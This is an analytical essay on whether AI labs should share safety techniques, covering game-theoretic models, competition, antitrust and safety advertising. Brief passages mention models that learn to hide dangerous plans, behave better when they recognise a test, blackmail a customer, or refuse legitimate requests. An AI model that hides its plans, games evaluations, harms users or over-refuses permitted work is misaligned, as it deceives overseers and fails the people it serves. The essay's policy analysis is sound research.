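Some details, such as a list of the exact phrases that a filter misses, help attackers more than they help other developers. Publishing text about AI misbehaving may also be risky, because a model trained on many descriptions of AIs deceiving people may become more likely to deceive people itself. The researcher Alex Turner calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment." The size of the effect is unclear, and developers can filter such text out of their training data, so this risk is a weak reason to hide a useful technique.

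Publishing also takes time that researchers could spend on something else. Suppose writing up a method takes two researchers six weeks each, or twelve weeks in total. If the paper would save four rivals ten weeks each, publishing saves 28 weeks overall. If the method is a small adjustment that would save each rival only two days, the paper is not worth writing. A short research note might be, and the closed-door essay suggests that labs create channels for early or uncertain results.

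### When a warning speeds up a rival

Sharing safety information can also reveal to rivals how far ahead a lab is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem mathematically. It opens with Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders prepare, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such vulnerabilities.

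In the model, a lab finds solid evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning contains no technical instructions and no direct information about the lab's progress. But advanced projects find such evidence more often, so a warning is some evidence that the lab is ahead. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research.

A worked example uses these values:

- *q* = 0.6 is the chance that a lab with such a finding is ahead.
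- *u* = 0.4 is how likely the rival must think this is before speeding up becomes worthwhile.
- *K_H* = 2 is what a lab that is ahead loses if the rival speeds up, and *K_L* = 1 is what any other lab loses.
- *C* = 5 is the highest cost of preparing a warning. The actual cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5.
- *b* is the lab's reward for warning, including the benefit of reducing the danger and any subsidy.

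Let *x* be the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning. A leading lab warns with probability (*b* − 2*x*)/5, and any other lab with probability (*b* − *x*)/5. The leading lab stays silent more often because it has more to lose.

The rival always speeds up after a warning if the reward reaches this threshold:

*K_H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K_H* − *K_L*)/(*q* − *u*) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8

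Below the threshold, *x* is the reward divided by 2.8.

| | Reward of 1.4 | Reward of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a lab that is ahead warns | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Chance that any other lab warns | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Rival's belief, after a warning, that the lab is ahead | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rival's belief stays the same because the labs and the rival adjust to each other. If the reward rose to 2.1 and *x* stayed at 0.50, more leading labs would warn and the rival's belief would rise to about 0.51, which would always make speeding up worthwhile. But if the rival always sped up, most leading labs would go silent and its belief would fall to 0.12, too low to justify speeding up. When *x* is 0.75, the belief is exactly 0.4 and the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

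Someone who looked only at the published warnings would see more warnings from the same labs, but would not see that the chance of a dangerous finding leading to both a warning and a faster rival had risen from 6% to 13.5%.

Ding also finds that a private channel to defenders can help. When a lab can report privately for a reward of 1.9 or publicly for 2.1, the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 0.75 to 0.10, and labs report about 39% of dangerous findings instead of 18%. If the rival were more likely to speed up, leading labs would all use the private channel instead.

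In the model, if a lab's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the lab itself, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even though they sometimes speed up a rival. The model therefore doesn't justify silence in general, although large outside rewards can make warnings increase the overall risk. These results are theoretical, and Ding says we can't tell from the public record whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. The belief stays exactly constant only if every rival has the same threshold for speeding up. If thresholds vary, it rises somewhat with the reward.

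Ding's model concerns warnings and doesn't fully carry over to techniques. Outside defenders can act on a warning without the rival seeing it, but a technique can't make the rival's product safer unless the rival receives it, so a private channel that excludes the rival doesn't help. An intermediary could pass on the technique without naming the inventor, though there are so few frontier labs that the rival might guess.

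A technique also changes the rival's own risk. In the model, a good safeguard makes speeding up look less dangerous, whereas a warning has the opposite effect. A rival that receives a safeguard might therefore move faster even if it learned nothing about the other lab's progress. Mine owners similarly used the Davy lamp to work more dangerous seams.

How much a safety technique reveals about its inventor's AI systems depends on what it is for. A monitor that can follow an agent through three weeks of work suggests that its inventor has agents that can work for three weeks, whereas a filter for insults reveals almost nothing. If leading labs withhold techniques for the same reason they withhold warnings in Ding's model, the techniques they withhold will tend to be those for the most advanced systems. But this reason no longer applies once a lab releases the product, because everyone can then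 see what it can do.

### Four cases

Suppose an AI company, Alder, keeps an inexpensive agent monitor secret and earns an extra $2 million a month from customers who leave its competitor, Birch. Meanwhile, Birch's unmonitored agents do $3 million of damage a month to people who are not its customers. If Alder shares the monitor, the damage stops, but most of the $2 million moves back to Birch. Birch could therefore pay Alder close to $2 million a month and be no worse off, unless competition pushes prices down. Alder should offer Birch a confidential licence. It may reasonably wait a few weeks to check that the monitor works, but it should not withhold it for two years to protect sales.

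Some training methods make models both safer and more capable. Suppose such a method cuts the risk from any given model by 20%, but sharing it leads rivals to release models that would otherwise be 10% riskier. The resulting risk is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of the original, so sharing still helps. If the new models would otherwise be 30% riskier, the result is 1.04, and sharing does harm. The break-even point is 25%. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, so a company should first try to separate the safety part and share it, or ask an independent body to review the method in confidence. It may withhold the rest if the danger of sharing looks larger than the benefit, but not just to keep the extra capability for itself.

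If disclosure would weaken a filter, the company should keep the detailed rules, training examples and known gaps out of public view. It can still publish the general design and share the details in confidence with other labs that have good security. Each recipient adds some risk of a leak. If five labs each have a 2% chance of leaking the details in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. That risk may be worth accepting for a weapons filter, since attackers can otherwise switch to another lab's chatbot that lacks one.

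Suppose Alder trains a model to avoid dangerous plans and finds that the model has only learned to hide them. Its rival Birch might try the same method, see good test results and release the model. Alder gains almost nothing by keeping quiet except Birch's mistake, which a two-page note could prevent. Alder should share the result quickly, and it may also have a separate duty to warn because the failure is a safety finding. If a failed method would only waste a rival's money, the case for sharing is much weaker, and Alder can reasonably decide that writing it up is not worth the time.

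## Whether competition on safety makes products safer

A company that keeps a safety technique to itself can argue that its rivals' customers will benefit anyway. If buyers prefer the safer product, rivals will have to improve theirs, by copying the technique or inventing their own. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". The argument works fairly well for faults that hurt paying customers, but it is much weaker for harm to everyone else, because they don't choose the product. Companies could agree to share techniques instead, but American carmakers made a similar agreement on pollution controls in 1955, and the government later accused them of using it to delay the technology.

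### What the race to the top needs

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values and says that building trustworthy systems is a collective responsibility, "and the market agrees". Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes the company's president as saying of customers, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'"

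Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company would try to turn it into "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need a reason for each decision. If competitors disliked this, he wrote, "you too should invest more in interpretability".

For this kind of competition to make products safer, four things have to be true:

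1. Buyers can tell which product is safer.
2. They care enough about the risk in question to switch or pay more.
3. The safer product is not much worse or more expensive in other ways.
4. Rivals can match it.

Mortgage lending supports Amodei's argument. The law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so a lender can see whether a model gives usable explanations and has its own reason to pay for one that does. A filter against weapons instructions does badly on the first two conditions, because the buyer never sees the attacks it stopped and the people it protects are mostly strangers to the buyer.

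Patents and secrecy affect the fourth condition. A company can't defend long exclusivity by citing a race to the top, because exclusivity slows the copying that is supposed to make the race worthwhile. Anthropic has published much of its interpretability research, so rivals in Amodei's example can at least build on its findings.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

The best-known test of whether safety sells is Ford's advertising for 1956, which made safety a main theme. Ford's "Lifeguard" design included stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed hub as standard, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, Ford went back to advertising style and power, and the American car industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

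The sales figures don't fully support that conclusion. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, before the campaign. Both companies made fewer cars for 1956 than for 1955, a boom year, and Ford's decline was apparently smaller. Accounts also differ on how many of Ford's buyers ordered seat belts. A common figure is 2%, but more favourable accounts put the share several times higher.

Ford's safety campaign probably neither helped nor hurt the company very much, which still weakens the case for a race to the top. Safety should have been easy to sell in cars, since buyers could see the belts in the showroom and would be protecting themselves and their families. Volvo later built a brand on safety, but for years most people didn't wear their seat belts even in Volvos. If demand for safety was modest in cars, a company selling protection for third parties should not expect much demand.

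### What AI customers notice

The evidence about business buyers of AI is mostly indirect. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that after Anthropic put strict safeguards on two new models, Fable and Mythos, customers complained about cost, how the company stored their data and the models refusing legitimate requests. In September 2026 Anthropic released updated versions and said its safeguards would activate 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity.

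This doesn't prove that customers made the models less safe, because a more accurate filter also intervenes less often, as Anthropic's improved jailbreak filter did. Customers can't easily tell a more accurate filter from a looser one, though. A biologist notices every time a model wrongly refuses to discuss a virus, but can't see when it helps someone else with a weapon. Customers' complaints therefore push companies to reduce false alarms more than missed attacks.

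In the same week, OpenAI took the opposite approach with its Astra model. It first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Both companies were preparing to go public, so they had to reassure governments as well as customers and investors. OpenAI may have been cautious more to reassure governments than to satisfy customers.

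Price matters to buyers too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models. The same article credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. That lead is consistent with Daniela Amodei's view that the market rewards safety, but equally consistent with customers liking how well Claude writes code.

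The best sign of demand for safety comes from consumers. After Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon over the use of its models, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). People evidently will reward a company for a stand they admire, but they were responding to a public dispute that anyone could follow in the news. A less visible improvement, such as a monitor that catches twice as many dangerous actions, wouldn't get that kind of attention.

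Serious failures are also rare, which makes it hard for a company to win customers by being safer. If one lab's agent blackmailed a customer, its competitors could not easily show that theirs never would, and some buyers might give up on AI agents altogether. A lab therefore has a selfish reason to share its safety technique, because it could lose business after a rival's scandal.

### What rivals have copied

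Anthropic's main evidence for a race to the top is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out which safeguards a model would need once it reached certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and that some companies later built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. It also reported that the policy had pushed its own staff to develop better filters, and that the ideas behind such policies had informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

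This is evidence of imitation, but it doesn't show that customers caused it. Anthropic published the policy, so rivals could copy it, and governments were asking for the same thing. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months to publish a framework. Meta published it in February 2025, the deadline that companies had accepted at a government summit in Seoul. Buyers can see whether a company has a framework but can't easily judge its quality, and most of the frameworks scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues checked them against practices from other industries.

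The same essay accepts that competition fixes some problems quickly. When a model becomes unreliable or untrustworthy, customers get upset, and a chief executive may promise fixes, even on a Sunday. Once one company finds a fix, the others have to find one too. But the essay distinguishes pressuring companies to be safer from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely, and argues that the race to the top has to go together with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum requirements for every developer. For a filter against weapons instructions, the minimum matters most, because attackers can choose the least protected model.

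Companies can also copy each other in lowering their safety standards. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) explains that a company normally has a commercial reason to make its product safe, since people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. But if several companies are developing similar products, each may cut its testing short because it fears that another will reach the market first. All of them might prefer to take longer if the others did too. OpenAI thought companies would be more likely to take precautions if they trusted their rivals to do the same and had little to gain from skipping them.

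Anthropic seems to have run into this problem. Its original policy said it would delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the February 2026 version drops that commitment when the company believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. Anthropic explained that it could implement the existing safeguards alone, but that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It also admitted that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

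*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, welcomed the honesty but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's share-offering documents as taking a similar position on slowing AI development. On his reading, Anthropic would let in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but the other measures had to apply across the industry. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, was less sympathetic, telling Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years.

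Rivals tended to copy safety measures that were public and fairly easy to adopt. A race to the top reasonably explains how such measures spread, but it gives little reason to expect companies to adopt a measure that would delay them by months.

### Who pays for safety in Tsoy's model

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model to study the narrower question of how much companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. The model has one AI provider and several competing firms that build the provider's AI into their products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice.

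Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Only the firms pay for accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

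Here *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the firm's own. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because general data is less useful to a travel agency than its own data. *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the accident problem, and *β* is how quickly training reduces it.

A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. That is a gain for the agency, but from the industry's point of view the sales have only moved. Each firm therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the profits of all the companies together. To measure the gap, let *m* be the number of firms and *γ* the similarity of their products, from 0 to 1. The benefit a firm sees in lower costs exceeds the industry's benefit by a factor of

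(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*)

If *β* is 1, the total amount of safety data rises with the square root of this factor. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to two invented markets in which the firms buy at least some data themselves.

| Each firm's safety data, compared with the level that maximises | Two firms, *γ* = 0.5 | Five firms, *γ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry profit | 15% more | 91% more |
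| Industry profit plus the benefit to consumers | 13% less | 9% more |

Even 91% more safety may not be too much, because the consumer benefit in the second row leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The best level of safety for the public could therefore be higher than either benchmark.

Adding competitors can make products less safe, because each firm sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. If *γ* stays at 0.5 and the number of firms rises from two to five, each firm's total falls by about 17%. The five firms still spend more than they would if they coordinated, but each product is less safe than with two firms.

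The provider, by contrast, buys too little data, because its safety training helps every firm but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose there are ten firms, a unit of data costs 1 for everyone, and the provider gets half the gain through a subscription fee. If *ρ* is 0.5, the cheapest arrangement for the industry is for the provider to buy 25 units of data, but it buys only 6.25. Each firm then buys 2.5 more units for itself. The provider saves 18.75, the firms spend an extra 25 in total, and the products are just as safe as they would have been.

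As long as the firms make up the difference, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make anyone less safe. A firm with no suitable data or engineers can't do this. If no firm adds any training, safety depends entirely on the provider, and its underinvestment can leave every product less safe. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a very strict one could make firms refuse the model or drive the provider out of the market.

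The model gives stronger support for a race to the top among the travel agencies than among frontier labs, because its main version has only one provider. It also assumes that accidents cost the firms money, which is disputed for many AI risks. If customers never find out about an accident and no regulator fines the firm, the firm has no reason in the model to prevent it.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for fairly clear reasons. Bad legal advice happens often enough for a company to measure it and see it decline with more training. A catastrophe might never have happened before, so there would be no accident rate to reduce. The company would also bear only part of the cost. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most 5% of that, and a company that cares only about profit will ignore the rest.

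### How long a lead should last

Even a company that competes honestly on safety may need some time before others copy its techniques. As with patents, extending that time is useful only if it leads to more inventions.

Suppose Alder is deciding whether to develop a technique that costs $10 million. The technique would save Alder $8 million in accident costs and bring in another $1 million from new customers for each month that only Alder has it. Two months of exclusivity would cover the remaining $2 million. Suppose also that the public would gain $3 million a month if Alder's rivals used the technique.

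| Alder's lead | Alder's gain after costs | What the public forgoes | Part that bought no extra invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2 million | Everything, because Alder doesn't develop it | – |
| 2 months | $0 | $6 million | $0 |
| 14 months | $12 million | $42 million | $36 million |

The first $6 million is worth paying, because without it there would be no technique to share. The other $36 million buys the public nothing, because a two-month lead would have been enough for Alder to develop the technique.

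Alder's best reply is that research often fails. If the project had only a 50% chance of success, Alder would need to earn $20 million when it worked in order to expect $10 million on average. Earning that much would take a 12-month lead, so a 14-month lead would waste only $6 million. A company that wants to justify a long lead should therefore be able to show what it spent on failures as well as on the project that worked.

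Alder may also get its two-month lead without keeping anything secret. If Birch needs three months to rebuild the technique from a published paper, Alder can publish on the day it launches and still recover its costs. Such delays are probably common in AI, where papers rarely include the training data. Real companies can't calculate the right lead this precisely, but they can set a publication date before they know how well the technique sells. If they wait, they will be most tempted to keep secret the techniques that attract the most customers.

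### The carmakers' smog agreement

If competition leaves rivals without a technique for too long, companies could agree to share everything. The American car industry is the strongest warning against this. After it became clear in the early 1950s that cars were a major cause of smog, the carmakers agreed on 1 July 1955 to license their pollution-control patents to one another royalty-free and to exchange technical data.

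This much was what critics of safety hoarding ask for, but the carmakers also agreed not to publish their development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented. The terms appear in federal judge Manuel Real's 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

Those conditions removed most of the reward for being first. If General Motors invented a good device, it could not announce the device without its rivals' permission, and the rivals would get it for free. Customers weren't demanding such a device either, because a cleaner car does very little for its own driver. Each company could also relax, knowing that no other member would embarrass it by showing regulators what was possible.

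In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association. According to TIME, it accused them of hindering pollution control since 1953. Its main example was a device, developed by General Motors, that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the customer only $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to all cars starting with the 1963 models, but the government said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait.

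The government also alleged that executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. According to the suit, the carmakers did so only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The suit also accused the carmakers of using their agreement to hold down the price they would pay outside companies for patents. The carmakers denied all the charges, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

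The case never went to trial. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) records that a grand jury had already spent 18 months on it without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both accept. Several states and cities objected because they wanted a trial, or at least an admission of guilt, to help them claim damages. The judge refused to let them join the case.

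The decree barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution controls. Under the *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), it also barred them from agreeing not to make individual statements to regulators, and required them to license the patents they had shared before the decree to anyone who asked, without charging royalties of their own. They could still do lawful joint research. The judgment states that the court had made no findings of fact and that the companies had admitted nothing.

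States and cities then sued to make the carmakers install pollution controls, at their own expense, on cars they had already sold. The states and cities claimed, for example, that the carmakers could have fitted crankcase devices nationwide starting with the 1960 models. But they conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue in the lawsuit, and that the carmakers had not conspired to stop outsiders from making devices.

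Real therefore assumed that the companies had agreed to delay, and he still ruled against the states. He reasoned that antitrust law protects competition and that the smog came from companies competing to sell cars. He dismissed more than 30 cases. He also noted that sharing patents was not illegal in itself, but he called the joint effort "less than spectacular" and wrote that some companies had often used the agreement for selfish ends.

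The agreement could therefore plausibly have delayed pollution controls, but neither case established that it did. The best evidence is its terms, which barred any company from launching a device without everyone's consent. That rule is hard to explain as a way of cleaning the air faster. However, General Motors' device reached every manufacturer without royalties, and competition alone might not have got it there sooner. Competition did not make buyers care more about smog, so the carmakers needed a regulator to set a deadline whichever way they organised their research.

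The case against this agreement is mainly a case against its veto. If AI companies want to share safety techniques, they can avoid the same problem in several ways:

- They can offer the technique to outsiders on the same terms as to members.
- Each company can publish and launch safeguards whenever it likes.
- Each can tell regulators what it thinks is possible, even if the others disagree.
- Each can decide for itself what an outsider's patent is worth.

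The Shared AI License Foundation does not meet the first condition, since only members get its licence. That doesn't make it unlawful, but licensing safeguards to everyone would make it harder to accuse the members of protecting themselves.

### What AI companies may agree on

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing agreements, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Nicholas Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) applies these rules to AI labs. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, covers the riskier arrangements.

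| What the labs do | Likely position under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One lab publishes a technique by its own decision | Very low risk, because there is no agreement |
| Labs do joint safety research or test each other's models | Courts would probably weigh benefits against harm |
| One lab pauses development by its own decision | Low risk |
| Labs agree to pause if any model fails a safety test | High risk, because courts may see it as an agreement to limit output |
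| Labs each promise to pause when a shared auditor tells them to | Risky, though an independent auditor would help their case |
| Labs agree on a minimum price for their safest models | Probably illegal, even if the money pays for safety work |
| Labs pause because a law requires it | No violation |

The first row matters most for safety techniques. A lab that wants its rivals to have a filter can publish it, or license it to each of them separately, without agreeing with them on how to compete. Antitrust law is therefore a poor reason to keep a finished technique secret, though it is a better excuse for not developing one together, because even a low risk of a lawsuit can deter a company. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why they left out unreleased models.

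In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had described arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. This made it less clear which kinds of cooperation the agencies would challenge. Felstead proposes new guidelines that explicitly cover AI safety research. A lab can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan, but that takes more time and work than consulting guidelines.

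Congress could go further in two ways. An existing law on joint research already makes courts weigh the benefits of qualifying projects and can limit the damages companies face. The law excludes agreements to limit output, but Felstead would amend it to allow temporary pauses tied to a specific danger. Alternatively, Congress could copy a 2015 cybersecurity law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats or "defensive measures". A filter against jailbreaks might already count as a defensive measure, though Felstead thinks naming AI in the law would be safer.

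In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

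Both chief executives have a point, and they may be thinking of different things. Altman is right about sharing techniques, which mostly needs no waiver. Amodei's request makes more sense for an agreement to slow down, where the legal risk is serious and a company that acts alone may fall behind. But a slowdown agreement is also closest to the one the carmakers allegedly made, since it lets competitors decide together when a product reaches the market.

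Guidance is probably enough for joint research and testing. If Congress does allow coordinated pauses, it should have someone other than the labs decide when a pause starts and ends, and set a date for the permission to expire. It should also leave every lab free to publish a safety technique during the pause, unlike the carmakers, who had to ask each other first.

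## When advertising safety is honest

Advertising a safety technique doesn't stop others from using it, so what matters is whether the claim is true and whether a buyer could find out if it weren't. An outsider can try to disprove a specific claim such as "our filter blocked 97% of the attacks in this test", but buyers mostly have to take "we are the responsible company" on trust.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

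| Claim | Evidence it needs | How secrecy about the method weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| "We use this method" | A description of the method, and proof that it runs on the product customers get | Buyers can't tell whether the method works or is even switched on |
| "Our product passed this test" | The test, the pass mark, the version tested, who ran it and what failed | Only a little, if outsiders can run the test themselves |
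| "Our product is safer than a rival's" | The same tests on both products, covering the risks the buyer cares about | Nobody can tell whether the result will hold outside the tests |
| "We are the responsible company" | A record of costly choices, and promises that others can check | Buyers see only the choices that the company publicises |

Claims about methods often describe effort. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, looked for faults in GPT-4o before its launch. That is specific enough to be useful, but buyers can't tell from the number of testers how many faults remained. Microsoft's first *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, from 2024, similarly lists 30 tools with more than 100 features. Anthropic says it meets an international standard for managing AI, which covers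 how a company organises its work and not how safe a particular model is.

Test results are better evidence, but they are easy to misread. Suppose Alder's filter blocks 97% of attacks. If an attacker tries 50 attacks, each with an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. So Alder should also report how well the filter works against repeated attempts. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, a problem that Anthropic's safety policy acknowledges.

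A comparison can mislead even if every number in it is correct. If Alder beats Birch on weapons questions and loses on self-harm, an advertisement that mentions only weapons gives parents the wrong idea. Comparisons also favour companies that don't publish their poor results. OpenAI published its image classifier's poor result for Black children, which can make it look worse than rivals that publish nothing.

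Keeping the method secret doesn't make any of these claims dishonest. Alder could let an independent auditor inspect the filter and confirm that it runs on the product Alder sells. Alder should advertise less confidently if it has neither an audit nor a test that outsiders can repeat.

### When a safety score mostly measures ability

Safetywashing means presenting a product or research as safer, or more relevant to safety, than the evidence supports. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied one way this can happen without anyone stating a false number. A company trains a more capable model, the model scores higher on a "safety" benchmark, and the company presents the score as progress on safety.

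The researchers took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 scores into one, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this ability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

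| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
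| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked ability. This matters for advertising because a more capable model could look safer on the first three benchmarks while containing more information that would help someone build a weapon (last row).

The paper criticises Google DeepMind for reporting one such score, from BBQ, as a safety result. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. Some questions come with text that doesn't reveal the answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. Others come with text that gives the answer, so the model mostly needs to read carefully. BBQ's creators included this second kind only as a contrast to the first, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with ability.

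A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. People are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. But a company that credits a safety technique for the improvement should compare the same model with and without that technique. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often drop this kind of control once a benchmark becomes popular.

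These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models included Llama 2 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than today's. In March 2025 several of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. It establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which supports the 2024 warning against treating accuracy as honesty. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole comparison on 2026 models, so the correlations could be quite different now.

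### Anthropic's promise to pause

No benchmark can show whether a company is responsible. Anthropic's best evidence of responsibility used to be its potentially costly 2023 promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it made that promise depend on its competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". The new policy has three commitments about competitors:

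- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as long as it needs to show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them.
- If it has strong evidence that one competitor has a clearly better safeguard, and it could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

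The third commitment gives other labs a good reason to publish. If Birch keeps a safeguard secret, Anthropic can't have strong evidence about it, so the commitment would have no effect.

Anthropic also gave a political reason. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, a Bloomberg report, quotes it as saying that policy had "shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth". The report calls the change one of the industry's most dramatic policy shifts and notes that Anthropic had billed itself for years as the safer alternative. Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is harsher, arguing that the promise to pause was the only binding part of the company's policy and that Anthropic replaced it with goals it will grade itself on. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380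 billion when it dropped it, so pausing had become far more expensive.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy always allowed revisions, and that Anthropic warned in earlier versions that it might change key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The new version also adds a sensible way to support a safety claim that rests on a secret method. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It may remove trade secrets from the public version, but if the models are highly capable and the cuts are significant, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and comment publicly on both the reasoning and the cuts.

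Changing the policy openly was more honest than keeping a promise Anthropic no longer expected to honour. But the old promise had helped build the company's reputation, and the company should not go on benefiting from it. Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, says the February revision was meant "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". That description leaves out competitors, the main reason for the change. A business customer who reads only that page could easily think the promise to pause still stands.

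Customers also have to keep up with revisions to safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. Some of these changes may be minor, but a company's claim that it follows its safety policy means little unless the company says which version it follows and what has changed.

### "Fear-based marketing"

A company can also advertise itself by warning people about its own product. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, was both a warning about software flaws and a sign of how capable the model was. Two weeks later, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed the announcement on the Core Memory podcast (*The Great Reset At OpenAI*, 2026) and, according to Ding, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

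Altman had some grounds for this. Anthropic published summaries of the model's benchmark results with the warning, and nobody needed the summaries to fix their software. A customer who hears that a model is too dangerous to release may also assume that the company's other models are unusually good.

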